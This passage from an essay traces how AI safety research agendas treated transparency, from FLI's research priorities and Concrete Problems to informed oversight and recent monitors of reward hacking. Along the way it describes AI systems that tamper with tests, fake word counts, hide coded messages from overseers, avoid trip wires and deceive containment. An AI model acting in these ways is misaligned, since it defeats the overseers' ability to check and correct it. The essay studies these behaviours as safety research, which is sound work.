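The ranges are often too wide to be useful, though. If two units both pass on x and a third subtracts one from the other, the result is always 0, but simple range-tracking gives anything from −1 to 1. Such errors accumulate over many layers. Someone who had worked out that the two units always cancel could use that fact in the proof and get a much tighter range. Interpretability could therefore help verification by finding structure that makes a proof short enough to complete. Russell and colleagues don't consider this. They conclude that much work remains before anyone can be confident that a learning agent will satisfy its design criteria in realistic conditions.

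"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" suggests building agents from separate components, such as a predictive model, a utility function and a learning element, and combining guarantees about each component into guarantees about the whole. Such an agent would probably also be easier to inspect, because a person who wanted to know its goal could look at the utility function. The paper recommends the design to make proofs easier and does not mention this benefit. A single large network trained end to end has neither advantage.

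### The passages that come nearest

The most promising passage is in the long-term part of the validity section. Russell and colleagues suggest studying how "learned representations of high-level human concepts" generalise, or fail to, in radically new contexts. If a system learned some concepts reliably, people might use them to define its tasks and constraints, which is roughly what the robot's designers needed for the cat. Researchers could examine the representations inside a model, or they could train a system on familiar cases and test it on strange ones without looking inside. The article doesn't favour either method. The survey has nearly the same passage but begins it with "reliable generalization of concepts", while the article has "strong guarantees for machine learning methods". The article's wording fits its general preference for guarantees.

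In the long-term section on verification, Russell and colleagues hope for a theory that connects formal specifications to physical states of affairs, and think it might allow rigorous demonstrations that a system cannot perform "certain kinds of reasoning". Unlike a proof about a system's actions, such a proof can't treat the system as a closed box, because someone first has to establish which computations inside it count as reasoning of the forbidden kind. For a trained network, this would be interpretability research.

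In its section on control, "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" includes the question of how to recognise when a person should take over from a machine. A driver who takes over a car at short notice would benefit a good deal from knowing what the car had detected and what it was about to do. The article treats the handover as a matter of designing systems and protocols and dividing tasks well between people and computers.

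Russell and colleagues also quote a panel that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence convened in 2008–09. One subgroup was sceptical of an "intelligence explosion", meaning rapid and sustained self-improvement by machines, but saw value in further work on "understanding and verifying the range of behaviors" of complex computer systems. The passage mentions understanding alongside verification, which Russell and colleagues don't do in their own words. But it refers to understanding behaviour, which people can study without looking inside a system. Russell and colleagues quote the passage to support research on superintelligence and don't take up the phrase.

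### The longer survey

The survey is 27 pages long, excluding references. According to Open Philanthropy, FLI issued a request for proposals soon after its January 2015 conference, along with a document expanding on its research priorities. The survey is very probably that document, since it shares much of its text with the article and addresses "potential grantees". It mentions transparency in several places.

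Two of them concern ethics. The survey calls for explicit ethical systems to be transparent and understandable, and it lists as a drawback of learned ethics that people may not be able to inspect what a system has learned. It suggests that people could validate an ethical system before anyone builds a superintelligence, either by inspecting its content by hand or by testing it in simulations. It expresses doubt that simulations could capture values as complicated as courage or love.

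Security gets more attention. The Future of Life Institute lists inspectability as one of four desirable attributes of a container for an untrusted AI system. It proposes a debugger that can examine a program inside a virtual machine without giving the program a way to exploit it. It also suggests that AI developers might adopt a container more willingly if it let them inspect their own software better than their usual tools do.

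The strongest case for transparency comes under the heading "Detecting intent to deceive". Suppose people have built a superintelligent system with alien goals and locked it in a very secure container. Eventually they will want to use it, and its work for them will influence the world. The system may know this and behave well in the container to win their trust. By the time they inspect it, it may have disguised itself. The contributors conclude that people need enough insight into the system's thinking to detect when it first has the idea of deceiving them, which makes transparency important, "perhaps even more so than containment per se". Inspection therefore has to begin before the system has a reason to hide anything, and a single examination at the end would be of little use. Soares and Fallenstein worried about the same danger but wanted to remove the system's reason to deceive.

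The survey then asks how well different AI architectures would allow people to read their beliefs and goals "from the outside". Later, in a list of research questions about architectures, it asks how well a system's transparency to human inspection scales with different architectures and methods, and cites MIRI's 2013 post on transparency, which MIRI's own agenda had left out. Researchers could make progress on this open question without first settling how to contain a superintelligence or give it ethics. The survey therefore comes close to treating transparency as a problem in its own right, although transparency is one item in a long list and has no heading.

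Russell and colleagues almost certainly knew about this material. Tegmark contributed project ideas to the survey, as did János Kramár and Richard Mallah, who had major input into the first version of the priorities. The survey's introduction thanks Russell, Dewey and Tegmark for the priorities document, which suggests that FLI's contributors added the passages on transparency to an existing text and that nobody cut them from the shorter priorities document. Either way, the article that *AI Magazine* printed, which is the version most readers know, doesn't contain them.

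The survey is also less confident in formal verification. It says that good software engineering may do more than verification to make large AI systems reliable, or that verification may be too expensive for the teams closest to superintelligence when they need it.

### What FLI paid for

In the summer of 2015, the Future of Life Institute announced in *$11M AI safety research program launched* that 37 research teams, chosen from nearly 300 applicants, would share about $7 million from Elon Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project. Its *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* page gives the first-round total as $6.5 million.

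One project, "Explanations for Complex AI Systems", led by Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon University, was directly about transparency. Its recommended funding was $200,000, about 3 per cent of the larger total. Veloso wanted robots to be transparent about their representations, choices and decisions so that people could question and correct them. Kumar (2016) reports in *AI Researcher Manuela Veloso* that her team worked with CoBots, service robots that had already travelled more than 1,000 kilometres, mostly out of sight and largely through the corridors and lifts of a university building.

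The team's method turns a record of a robot's route into English. It divides the route into segments and describes each in a phrase, with more or less detail depending on who is asking. A developer might want the battery levels, while a visitor might want only the travel time between two offices. In another study, the team collected people's requests in dialogue and trained a language model to match each request to the right level of detail.

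This is a useful but modest kind of transparency. CoBots find their way by matching the walls they detect to a map of the building, so the team already knew what the robots' internal quantities meant and had to put them into words. Explaining a network is a different problem when nobody knows what its parameters mean. Describing where a robot went also doesn't explain why it went there, and Kumar writes only that the robots would "hopefully" convey their reasons.

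Tom Dietterich, who told the story about the air bubbles, also received a recommendation for a $200,000 grant. The summary and abstract on the Future of Life Institute's *Robust and Transparent Artificial Intelligence Via Anomaly Detection and Explanation* page describe only methods for noticing unfamiliar situations and acting cautiously in them, although the title includes "transparent" and "explanation". Percy Liang's project had a similar purpose, and the institute's *Predictable AI via Failure Detection and Robustness* page lists $255,160 for it. Liang complained that most systems cannot detect when their underlying assumptions no longer hold. In the theorem's terms, both researchers wanted a system to notice that φ had become false, which would help even if nobody understood how the system worked.

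Other projects dealt with related questions. Fuxin Li wrote that "very little is understood" about deep networks. He planned to study why their training succeeds and how far to trust each prediction, but not what their parts represent. Kaj Sotala proposed to study whether deep learning could acquire moral concepts the way people do. Benja Fallenstein's proposal for MIRI included first steps towards formalising ontology identification.

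The grants for verification followed the article more closely. Alex Aiken planned to build software that writes its own inference algorithms and proves them correct by the laws of probability. André Platzer wanted to reduce the labour of verifying AI that controls physical machines. His tool KeYmaera had already helped to check ACAS X, a system that prevents aircraft collisions, but the work took considerable effort. FLI also funded Bas Steunebrink of the Swiss laboratory IDSIA, who argued that proofs about self-modifying machines run into logical paradoxes and need such unrealistic assumptions that they end up "not proving much at all". He proposed letting a machine change itself in small, reversible steps and testing each change against experience.

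## Concrete Problems in AI Safety: three mentions of transparency

Like Steunebrink, Amodei and colleagues preferred experiments to proofs. They admired the formal verification of aircraft collision avoidance but thought such proofs were often infeasible for modern machine learning, so they picked five problems that researchers could start testing immediately. Transparency is not one of the five, but the body of *Concrete Problems* mentions it three times: as a possible remedy for side effects, as a possible result of giving an agent rare but reliable feedback, and as one of six related topics listed without discussion. Only the list entry is about understanding what happens inside a neural network.

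### Where the process went wrong

Amodei and colleagues sorted accidents by the step at which things went wrong, and used the office-cleaning robot to illustrate each problem.

The designer may write down the wrong objective function, which leads to harm even if the robot learns perfectly from unlimited data. Avoiding negative side effects means, for instance, keeping the robot from knocking over a vase to clean faster. Avoiding reward hacking means keeping it from earning reward in ways that defeat the purpose, such as pouring bleach down the drain when its designer measures cleaning by how much bleach it uses.

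The designer may instead know the right objective but be unable to consult it often. Scalable oversight is the problem of getting the robot to follow that objective anyway. For example, the robot should throw out sweet wrappers but put aside stray phones, even if it can only occasionally ask whether anyone has lost something.

Even with the right objective, the robot may do harm because its training data or model is inadequate. Safe exploration means that the robot can experiment with mopping but never puts a wet mop in an electrical socket. Robustness to distributional shift means that a robot that has never seen a pet should recognize that the situation is unfamiliar before it tries to wash one with soap.

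Opacity has no natural place in this scheme, because it is not a step at which a design goes wrong. A robot with the right objective and good training would clean the office safely even if nobody could read its network. Opacity does harm when something has already gone wrong and nobody can tell. But the same is partly true of scalable oversight, which concerns how much people can practically check, so "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" could have stretched the scheme to include transparency.

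### A reward for being easy to read

Nobody can list every object a robot should leave alone, so Amodei and colleagues looked for general ways to discourage side effects. One is a penalty for change, which reduces the reward by d(s, s₀), the distance between the office's present state s and its starting state s₀. But a robot with this penalty would also resist changes that people make to the office. A better penalty would compare the office with how it would look if the robot had stood still, although suddenly standing still is a bad baseline for a robot carrying a heavy box.

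"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" credits Greg Wayne with a different idea, the "reward autoencoder". An autoencoder is a pair of networks trained together to reconstruct an input accurately. The encoder turns the input into a code, and the decoder tries to reconstruct the input from the code. In the reward autoencoder, the input is the agent's reward function and the code is the agent's actions. The agent has goal transparency if an observer who sees only its actions can easily recover its goal.

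Some invented numbers show how this would work. Someone sends the cleaning robot either to empty the bins or to wash the cups, with equal probability. An onlooker who didn't hear the instruction sees the robot go round a large table, on the left or on the right. One version of the robot goes left on 90 per cent of its trips to the bins and 10 per cent of its trips to the cups. By Bayes' rule, an onlooker who sees it go left should conclude

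P(bins | left) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9.

Another version goes left on 60 per cent of trips to the bins and 40 per cent of trips to the cups. The same calculation gives 0.6, so the onlooker has learned very little. Robot motion researchers call this property legibility. *Teammates, Am I Clear?* (2025) defines it the same way, as the probability that a person assigns to a goal after seeing part of the agent's path.

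If the reward also includes a bonus of β times the probability that the onlooker gives to the true goal, the 90/10 robot earns an average bonus of (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1)β = 0.82β, because it takes the misleading side on one trip in ten. The 60/40 robot earns (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4)β = 0.52β. If the clearer routes are a little longer, the 90/10 robot might earn 9 for the task itself and the 60/40 robot 10. Without a bonus, training favours the 60/40 robot. Once β exceeds about 3.3, training favours the 90/10 robot, which is easier to read. At β = 5, for example, the totals are 13.1 for the 90/10 robot and 12.6 for the 60/40 robot.

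Amodei and colleagues hoped that this would reduce side effects without anyone having to list them. Actions with many side effects might be harder to trace to a single goal, so they would earn a smaller bonus. For example, if the robot soaks the carpet on its way to the cups, an onlooker could reasonably think its goal is to clean the carpet.

That works only if the onlooker considers carpet-cleaning a possible goal. If bins and cups are the only candidates and the robot breaks a vase on every trip, the broken vase is equally likely under both goals, so it cancels out of Bayes' rule and the bonus stays the same. If the robot breaks the vase only on the way to the bins, the bonus goes up, because the broken vase identifies the goal with certainty and the bonus favours distinctive actions even when they are harmful.

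Later work on legibility has the same feature. The method in *The Mirror Agent Model* (2026) penalises an agent for actions that would be likely if it had a different goal. In a test where the agent travels through tunnels containing coloured regions, a stronger penalty makes it keep further from the colours associated with other goals. The agent avoids those regions because crossing them would mislead an observer, whether or not it would do any harm.

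The closest thing to an experiment on the 2016 idea comes from Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, which doesn't cite *Concrete Problems*. They put an agent called Alice on a 5 by 5 grid with two equally likely goals, the top left and top right corners. Alice maximised her ordinary reward plus β times the mutual information between her goal and her actions, which is the average amount by which seeing the actions reduces an observer's uncertainty about the goal. (In the table's example, it is 0.53 bits for the 90/10 robot and 0.03 bits for the 60/40 robot, out of a possible 1.) They then froze Alice and trained a second agent, Bob, who had to work out her goal by watching her.

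With a positive β, Alice revealed the goal with her first move. With a negative β, she went straight up and turned only when she had to, and Bob took about 30 per cent longer to reach the goal than when she shared it. When Alice had no bonus, Bob's results were closer to the sharing case than to the hiding one, so most of the difference came from teaching her to hide. In another game, an Alice trained to hide gave up reward to conceal where she was going, by learning to take a longer route on about half of her starts.

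Strouse and colleagues also point out a weakness that would matter for safety. Mutual information sets an upper limit on what an observer could infer, and a real observer may infer less. If the decoder is itself a network, the cleaning robot could signal its goal through tiny wheel movements that the decoder would read perfectly but a person would never notice. Their grids also contained nothing to break, so they did not test the claim about side effects. Amodei and colleagues had proposed a suitable test, in which an agent moves a block through a room full of vases that change position in every episode, but they meant it for side-effect methods in general.

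### Rare but reliable feedback

The discussion of scalable oversight treats transparency as a matter of incentives. A user might need hours to judge properly how well a robot has cleaned an office, far too long for every training example. Amodei and colleagues suggested semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the agent sees its true reward on only a small fraction of occasions but has to do well on all of them. The rest of the time, it would rely on signals that are easier to obtain. The robot might learn that the user's answer to "is the room clean?" predicts the detailed evaluation quite well, and later that visible dirt is an even easier signal to check.

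"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggests that semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which an agent sees its reward only some of the time, "may incentivize communication and transparency", partly because it discourages concealment. Suppose the user of a cleaning robot inspects the office thoroughly on one evening in ten, chosen at random, and glances round it on the others. Sweeping a mess under the rug takes the robot no effort, while cleaning it up takes effort that reduces its payoff by 0.3. If a satisfied glance is worth 1, hiding earns 1 and cleaning earns 0.7, so training on glances teaches the robot to hide messes. If only thorough inspections count, and they always find the mess, hiding earns 0 and cleaning still earns 0.7. The robot can't predict which evenings the inspections will fall on, so it does best by cleaning properly every time.

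Because true rewards are so rare, the robot has to learn mostly from the user's glances, which are useful only if they predict the inspections. Hiding a mess breaks the connection between the user's reaction and the real reward. If the robot shows the user exactly what it has done, the user's reactions predict the inspections much better, and the robot can learn faster from them. It would then have a reason to keep the user informed.

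The point about concealment is fairly solid, but the point about communication requires more than ordinary reinforcement learning. Training strengthens actions that lead to reward, and showing the user what is behind the sofa brings no reward in itself. It only makes later learning more efficient, so the designers would also have to reward the robot for learning efficiently. The incentive would also fade, since a robot that can already predict the result of an inspection gains nothing from another one.

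This argument depends on reliable inspections. If the inspector never looks under the rug, the robot still gains by hiding things there. Helping an overseer who can't recognise a bad action even on close inspection is a separate problem, which MIRI's second agenda calls informed oversight. The argument also applies only to transparency about results. A robot could show the user every corner of the office while its network remained unreadable.

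Amodei and colleagues suggested trying the approach on Atari games, with an agent that rarely sees its true score and relies on the score displayed on screen. In one variation, the agent can alter the displayed score without changing the real one, which would test whether it learns to leave the display alone. They did not propose a way to measure whether an agent becomes more communicative. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" treats transparency here as a possible result of good oversight rather than a means of achieving it.

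### One line among the related problems

*Concrete Problems* has a list near the end headed "Related Problems in Safety", with entries for privacy, fairness, security, abuse, transparency and policy. Each entry consists of a question and a few citations. The transparency question is "How can we understand what complicated ML systems are doing?", and its four citations are all to work from 2015 and 2016.

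Olah's essay *Visualizing Representations* (2015) uses flat maps to show how a network arranges its data internally and which inputs it treats as similar. Jason Yosinski and colleagues, in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015), presented software that displays how the units of an image network respond to a picture or a live video. For "Inceptionism", Olah and two co-authors adjusted images until a network strongly recognised a chosen object in them. The images produced for dumbbells also included arms, presumably because the training photographs so often showed someone lifting them. Anh Nguyen and colleagues (2016) used a second network to generate the images that most activate a given unit, and these looked much more natural.

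The dumbbells show how such work could help with accidents. A robot that recognised dumbbells partly by the arms might fail to see one lying on the floor, a case of distributional shift, and the picture would warn its designers in advance. Amodei and colleagues didn't make this connection. They wrote that all six topics had "urgency and great promise" and were likely to intersect fruitfully with their own five problems, but they didn't say where transparency would intersect with them. Olah wrote or co-wrote two of the four cited works, so the team knew the field.

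*Concrete Problems* never suggests, in its discussion of the five problems, looking inside a network to find out what it has learned. Anyone who says the paper treats interpretability as a cross-cutting aid is therefore reading a good deal into one general sentence about intersections.

### Watching what the system does

Researchers now hope to use interpretability for several tasks for which Amodei and colleagues proposed other methods, most of which rely on a system's behaviour or inputs. To detect whether an agent is inclined to hack its reward, they proposed trip wires. Designers deliberately leave a plausible vulnerability that an agent with the right values would not exploit, monitor it, and stop the agent immediately if it exploits it. This does not require understanding the agent. But Amodei and colleagues acknowledged that a sufficiently capable agent might recognise a trip wire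 and avoid it while doing less obvious harm elsewhere, in which case the untouched trip wire would falsely suggest that the agent was safe.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* suggests finding flaws in a reward function by turning it into an agent that searches for situations the system rates highly and a person rates badly. This approach also treats the system as a black box.

Amodei and colleagues come nearer to interpretability in their proposal for agents that plan with an explicit model of the world. The designers would base the reward on the future states that the agent predicts, so that they could penalise it for planning to replace its reward function before it did so. A person or a program would have to recognise when a predicted future is one in which the reward function is gone. That is hard for the same reason that finding the diamond was hard for Soares and Fallenstein, since no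 part of a learned model is labelled "reward function". The paper doesn't discuss this difficulty.

For unfamiliar inputs they relied mostly on statistics. Suppose engineers train a speech recogniser on recordings of which 10 per cent are noisy, and it gets 40 per cent of the noisy ones wrong and 5 per cent of the clean ones. Its overall error rate is 8.5 per cent. Its users then turn out to live in noisier places, where half of all speech is noisy. If p₀(x) is the probability of an input x in training and p*(x) its probability in use, the engineers can weight each old example by p*(x)/p₀(x), which is 5 for noisy recordings and about 0.56 for clean ones. The estimated error rate becomes

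5 × 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.56 × 0.9 × 0.05 ≈ 0.225,

so they can expect 22.5 per cent errors without examining the network or labelling any new recordings.

The method cannot handle the robot's first pet, because p₀ is then zero and the weight is infinite. It also assumes that the right answer for a given input stays the same. Amodei and colleagues call this assumption very strong and untestable, and say it could lead to silent failures. It would have failed for the pneumonia model as soon as a hospital acted on the model's ratings. *Concrete Problems* also covers statistical methods with weaker assumptions.

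### Catching reward hacking from the inside

Ten years later, researchers can sometimes detect reward hacking by reading a model's internal states. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave programming problems to Qwen3-8B, a small language model, and let it revise its answers for up to three turns. In one version of the task, the model could edit the tests as well as its solution, so it could pass by tampering with the tests instead of fixing its code. They collected 173,561 attempts and used GPT-5.4 to judge most of them for signs of cheating. They trained simple classifiers to recognise cheating from the numbers Qwen3-8B computes internally as it writes.

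If one of two attempts at the same problem cheats, a perfect monitor always gives it the higher score, and a useless one does so half the time. The best monitor that used only the model's internal states while it was writing did so 98.7 per cent of the time. A classifier that used only 22 features of the finished files managed 98.5 per cent, and combining the two kinds of evidence gave 99.7 per cent. Running the model again over the finished files and reading its internal states then gave 99.8 per cent, but took extra computation. Internal states therefore added only a little on average, although they helped more when the model could not edit the tests, and the states from the writing were available before the model had finished.

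Jiang and colleagues also used the monitor in training, with the reward R − λψ, where R is 1 if the visible tests pass and ψ is the monitor's score between 0 and 1. If λ is 0.5, a cheat that passes and gets the full penalty still earns 0.5, which is more than the 0 for an honest failure. At that setting, 81 per cent of passing solutions were cheats, about the same share as with no penalty. With λ at 2 or 10, the share fell to between 1 and 5 per cent, and honest passes rose from 5–8 per cent of attempts to 27–32 per cent.

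Soares and Fallenstein had warned that an agent trained against a deception detector would learn whatever deceptions the detector missed. This happened with a detector based on word frequencies. The model learned to cheat without writing comments, and by step 240 cheats again made up 46 per cent of passing solutions in training. The internal monitor, which was not used in that run, still flagged 96 per cent of those cheats. But a penalty based on the 22 file features also remained effective over 240 steps, so a monitor doesn't need access to a model's internals to remain effective through this much training.

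The setting made detection easy. The instructions told the model to pass the tests "BY ANY MEANS NECESSARY", and an early version that said only that the tests were read-only produced no cheating in 160 attempts. Jiang and colleagues ran the training experiments on a single small model and did not test attacks designed to fool the monitor. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, had found similar signals in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Their F1 scores ranged from 0.78 to 0.96 on versions trained entirely on reward-hacking examples (F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, and its maximum is 1). Their classifiers learned to distinguish a hacking version of a model from a normal one, which is slightly different from recognising a hack.

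Many language models also write out their reasoning before they answer, which is much easier to read than their internal states but can be misleading. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, trained pairs of models from the same starting point, one with a correct reward and one with a faulty reward. In one task, the instructions set a word limit, but the faulty reward encouraged the model to exceed it. The model trained on the faulty reward still reasoned about how to stay within the limit, then wrote up to three times as much. Across three tasks and three starting models, another model that read the reasoning flagged only 18 per cent of the reward hacks.

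For cases like this, where the reasoning looks innocent, Xinpeng Wang and colleagues devised a test in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) that doesn't depend on the content of the reasoning. They cut the reasoning off at earlier and earlier points and made the model answer. A model that has found the answer in, say, the problem's ID number will earn the reward after very little reasoning, whereas a model that solves the problem honestly needs most of its reasoning. They report gains of more than 65 per cent in mathematics over their strongest monitor that reads the reasoning. The test depends on cheating taking less work than solving the problem.

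Yan and Hewitt tried to make the reasoning more informative, which amounts to a modern form of goal transparency. They showed a language model some outputs from the faulty training run, along with their rewards, and asked it to describe what the reward favoured. They then restarted training with the description added to half of the prompts, so that the model learned to state the goal in its reasoning even when the description was absent. The monitor now flagged 85 per cent of hacks. One model wrote, "We need to produce buggy solution".

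The hacking fell only slightly, from 87 per cent of outputs to 79 per cent on average, which isn't surprising because the faulty reward still reinforced it. An observer could now read the model's goal, but the goal was no better. The method also produced false alarms. In one task, models scored pairs of answers that people liked equally. The correct reward was highest for a tie, and the monitor flagged properly trained models that said they were aiming for one.

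## The informed oversight problem: transparency as help for an overseer

In 2016 Paul Christiano, a co-author of *Concrete Problems*, wrote a blog post called "The informed oversight problem", about systems that learn from a person's judgement of their actions. Christiano had proposed "approval-directed" agents, which take the actions that a person would rate highly after some thought. Taylor and colleagues explain that "do what a trusted person would approve of" might be fairly easy to turn into an objective function, and that a machine might be able to maximise it without many bad side effects. But the person has to be able to tell good actions from bad ones, and Christiano saw that even a person more intelligent than the machine could fail to do this.

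Informed oversight is the third of eight topics in MIRI's machine-learning agenda. Taylor and colleagues ask how to train a reinforcement learner to act in ways that help an intelligent overseer assess it accurately. They review transparency research under this topic, as something that could help the overseer, which gives transparency a subordinate place in the agenda.

### Easier to do than to detect

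Taylor and colleagues imagine a system that learns to write novels from a large collection of human-written ones. The system may be much less intelligent than its reader by most measures, but it can still copy a novel and disguise the copy with a simple rewriting scheme, so that a text search finds nothing. A reader who compared the copy with the original would notice straight away, but might have to go through a whole library to find the one book the system copied.

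Some invented scores show what this does to training. Suppose the reader gives an honest story 7 out of 10. A plagiarised one is better written and gets 9 if the reader doesn't notice, but only 2 if the reader does. If the chance of detection is p, the expected score for plagiarism is

9(1 − p) + 2p = 9 − 7p.

The expected score for plagiarism is 8.3 if the chance of detection, p, is 10 per cent, so training favours plagiarism, but it falls to 2.7 if p is 90 per cent, and training then favours honest work. Plagiarism and honest work have equal expected scores when p is 2/7, or about 29 per cent. The system can learn to plagiarise without intending to deceive, because training reinforces whatever scored well.

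A harsher penalty lowers the detection rate needed to discourage plagiarism. If the reader gives detected plagiarism −20 instead of 2, a rate of about 7 per cent is enough. But no penalty works if the overseer can never detect the offence. In Taylor and colleagues' second example, which they admit is less plausible, a system that draws pictures of cats hides a coded message for an outsider in each picture. If the code is good enough, nobody without the key can distinguish these pictures from innocent ones, however intelligent they are. The overseer has to give both kinds the same score, so the reward doesn't discourage the messages.

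Arbital's *Informed oversight* states more exactly what the overseer needs. An agent A chooses an action y, whose real value is U(y), and an overseer B gives it the reward B(y). If B(y) is an "efficient estimate" of U(y) relative to A, then maximising the reward is the same, from A's point of view, as maximising the real value. Roughly, this means that A knows nothing that would let it predict B's errors. B can be wrong quite often, provided A can't tell when. The plagiarism example fails this condition because the plagiarist knows where the story came from and the reader doesn't, so the plagiarist knows that a score of 9 is too high.

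The condition requires the overseer to know whatever the agent knew that bears on the action. Being more intelligent than the agent isn't enough, because the overseer may never have thought of something the agent did.

When a reader asked for an example with higher stakes than plagiarism, Christiano described an agent that protects its user's computer from attackers. The user rewards it whenever there seems to have been no attack. The agent may then look for ways to make the user believe there was no attack, such as interfering with whatever would have revealed one. The user could watch all the data that crosses the network and learn almost nothing, because harmless and harmful traffic can look the same to someone who doesn't know what it does.

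Informed oversight differs from scalable oversight, the problem in *Concrete Problems* of an objective that is impractical to evaluate often. Unlimited free time would solve the scalable oversight problem for the cleaning robot's user, who could inspect the office thoroughly every evening, but it would not help with the cat pictures. Taylor and colleagues make much the same distinction. For them, informed oversight concerns systems that are complex and may be deceptive, even if feedback is easy to get. The novel is an intermediate case, since a reader with unlimited time could compare it with every book ever published.

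### Showing the overseer how the agent thinks

When an agent knows something its overseer doesn't, an obvious remedy is to let the overseer see the agent's thinking as well as its action. In Arbital's terms, the overseer B could then use all of the agent A's information, and B(y) would be an efficient estimate after all. According to the page, however, B would have to understand A's mental architecture, and a solution that assumed very little about how A works would be better. This objection is serious for a trained network because nobody can interpret its parameters.

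Christiano thought transparency would work for some agents. If a system kept an external memory or used attention (a mechanism by which a network selects the parts of its input to draw on), its overseer could check which works of art it looked at before it produced its own. But a network may also have memorised features of a particular work during training, so that they are spread through its parameters and it never has to look them up. Christiano wrote that new techniques would be necessary to make that information available. He wasn't sure there was any general way to give an overseer enough insight, and thought there might be inherent limits on delegation.

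He did not think the overseer would have to understand everything about the network. When somebody asked whether it would be enough to check that the network wasn't doing anything malign, he replied that the overseer must understand what facts the model "knows". That is still a demanding requirement, and it is much the same as the one in the Alignment Research Center's later problem about the diamond in the vault.

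Insight into an agent's thinking could also protect the overseer from manipulation. An agent could try to fool its overseer in many ways, and it is hard to guard against all of them. An overseer who could see which one the agent chose could concentrate on that one. A commenter objected that training might produce an agent that fools the overseer without planning to. Training searches for whatever earns a high reward, and it might find an agent that thinks about some unrelated subject in a way that happens to trigger a flaw in the overseer's judgement. In reply, another commenter suggested inspecting the network throughout training and, if a problem appeared, retraining from the point just before it. That could work, but the overseer would have to recognise the problem early, when there is less of it to see.

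An overseer could also give a low score to any action it doesn't understand. Christiano argued that this would make the system much less useful. Some actions work well for reasons that are very hard to discover, though an agent may learn from a lot of data that they work. If the overseer rejects all of these actions, other people's less cautious systems will do better, but if it accepts them because they have worked before, it is again rewarding actions that look good. The rule itself is also unclear, since practically any action has some consequences that nobody foresees.

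Taylor and colleagues reached a similar verdict on the transparency research of the time, which they hoped would let people evaluate a system's internal reasons as well as its decisions. They called it a good first step, but it had not yet dealt with systems capable enough to manipulate or bypass their supervisors, and they thought a lot of work remained before anyone would know what sort of guarantee to ask for. They also mentioned transparency when discussing how to detect ambiguities in training data. People may need "more transparent hypothesis spaces" to work efficiently with a system that asks them questions, meaning that they should be able to understand the explanations it is choosing among.

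### A report with every action

Christiano suggested that a system could produce both an action a and a report r to help the overseer evaluate the action. The novelist's action would be the story, and its report might list the books that the story refers to or copies from. The overseer then doesn't have to read a network, because the system puts what it knows into a form that a person can use. This approach also creates two problems, which Taylor and colleagues left open.

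One difficulty is deciding what the report should contain. A list of sources would expose plagiarism but not a message hidden in a picture, and a form that covered both would miss any offence nobody had thought of. Taylor and colleagues didn't know what kind of report would be open-ended enough to catch all three. A report in ordinary prose could mention anything, but the overseer would then have to judge whether it left something out, which is not much easier than judging the story itself.

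Some facts are also easier to report than others. Arbital has an example in which an agent solves a Sudoku-like puzzle with many solutions and hands over only part of its answer. The overseer can solve the puzzle too, but its own solutions are mostly different, so it can't tell whether this part belongs to a complete solution. The agent can settle the matter by showing the rest, and it is easy to give it a reason to do so. An agent that has drawn an innocent cat has no such option. As an unsigned comment on the page points out, there is a short proof that a picture contains a message but no short proof that it doesn't. The overseer therefore needs the agent to volunteer evidence against its own work. (Arbital mentions that the agent could generate its pictures in a provably random way, but this solves only the one problem.)

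The other difficulty is how to reward a report. Christiano considered adding a measure of the report's informativeness to the overseer's evaluation of the action. In *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, Saunders explains that if an honest explanation would lower an action's score, the agent will tend either to withhold it or to choose actions based on how well it can explain them rather than how good they are.

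Both failures appear in the example of the novelist. Suppose the reader catches 10 per cent of plagiarism unaided, and a frank report on a plagiarised story earns a bonus of b. An honest story has nothing much to reveal, so its report earns no bonus. The options are then:

| What the system does | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| Writes an honest story | 7 |
| Plagiarises and keeps quiet | 8.3 |
| Plagiarises and reports it | 2 + b |

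The system does best to plagiarise and keep quiet if b is less than 6.3, and to plagiarise and report it if b is more than 6.3, because plagiarism gives it something interesting to report. No value of b makes the honest story the best choice. Even if the reader catches 90 per cent of plagiarism unaided, a bonus above 5 would make reported plagiarism more rewarding than honest work.

Saunders proposed two changes. The overseer evaluates each action before reading its explanation, but with the benefit of all earlier explanations, and it rewards only new information. The first time the system plagiarises, it gets its 8.3 plus the bonus. The overseer then learns the trick from the explanation. If this raises the detection rate to 90 per cent, the next attempt earns 2.7 and no bonus, so an honest story earns more. The system gains nothing by saving a trick for later, because each action counts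 as a separate episode and the system maximises reward only in the current one.

This removes the conflict between explaining an action well and getting a good score for it. But it also rewards the system for trying every trick once, which is acceptable when the system is writing novels but would be alarming if one of the tricks could do permanent damage. Saunders lists other weaknesses. The system would be hard to train because it gets only one reward for each kind of explanation. It may also be able to carry out a deception before it can explain it. And the method doesn't help with a deception if the overseer learns nothing about similar cases from the explanation.

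A second proposal, Saunders's *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, aims to discourage forbidden actions that an overseer would have difficulty recognising. It assumes that designers can describe a set of advice in which at least one piece would always expose the concealment. For the novel, the set could be a list of every published book. For an offence that nobody has thought of, it's hard to see what the set would be.

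### Confessions

In December 2025, OpenAI tried something very like Christiano's pair of outputs on a large language model. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to follow its answer with a "confession" on request. The confession must list every explicit and implicit instruction the answer should have satisfied, assess whether it satisfied each one, and mention any uncertainties or difficult judgements. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty and completeness. According to the ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, the researchers used this procedure 25 per cent of the time. In those cases the model still did the task but learned only from its confession.

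In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model couldn't easily count the words, so it wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence whatever its real length. In its confession, the model wrote that the answer had not complied and that the first sentence didn't seem to have 12 words.

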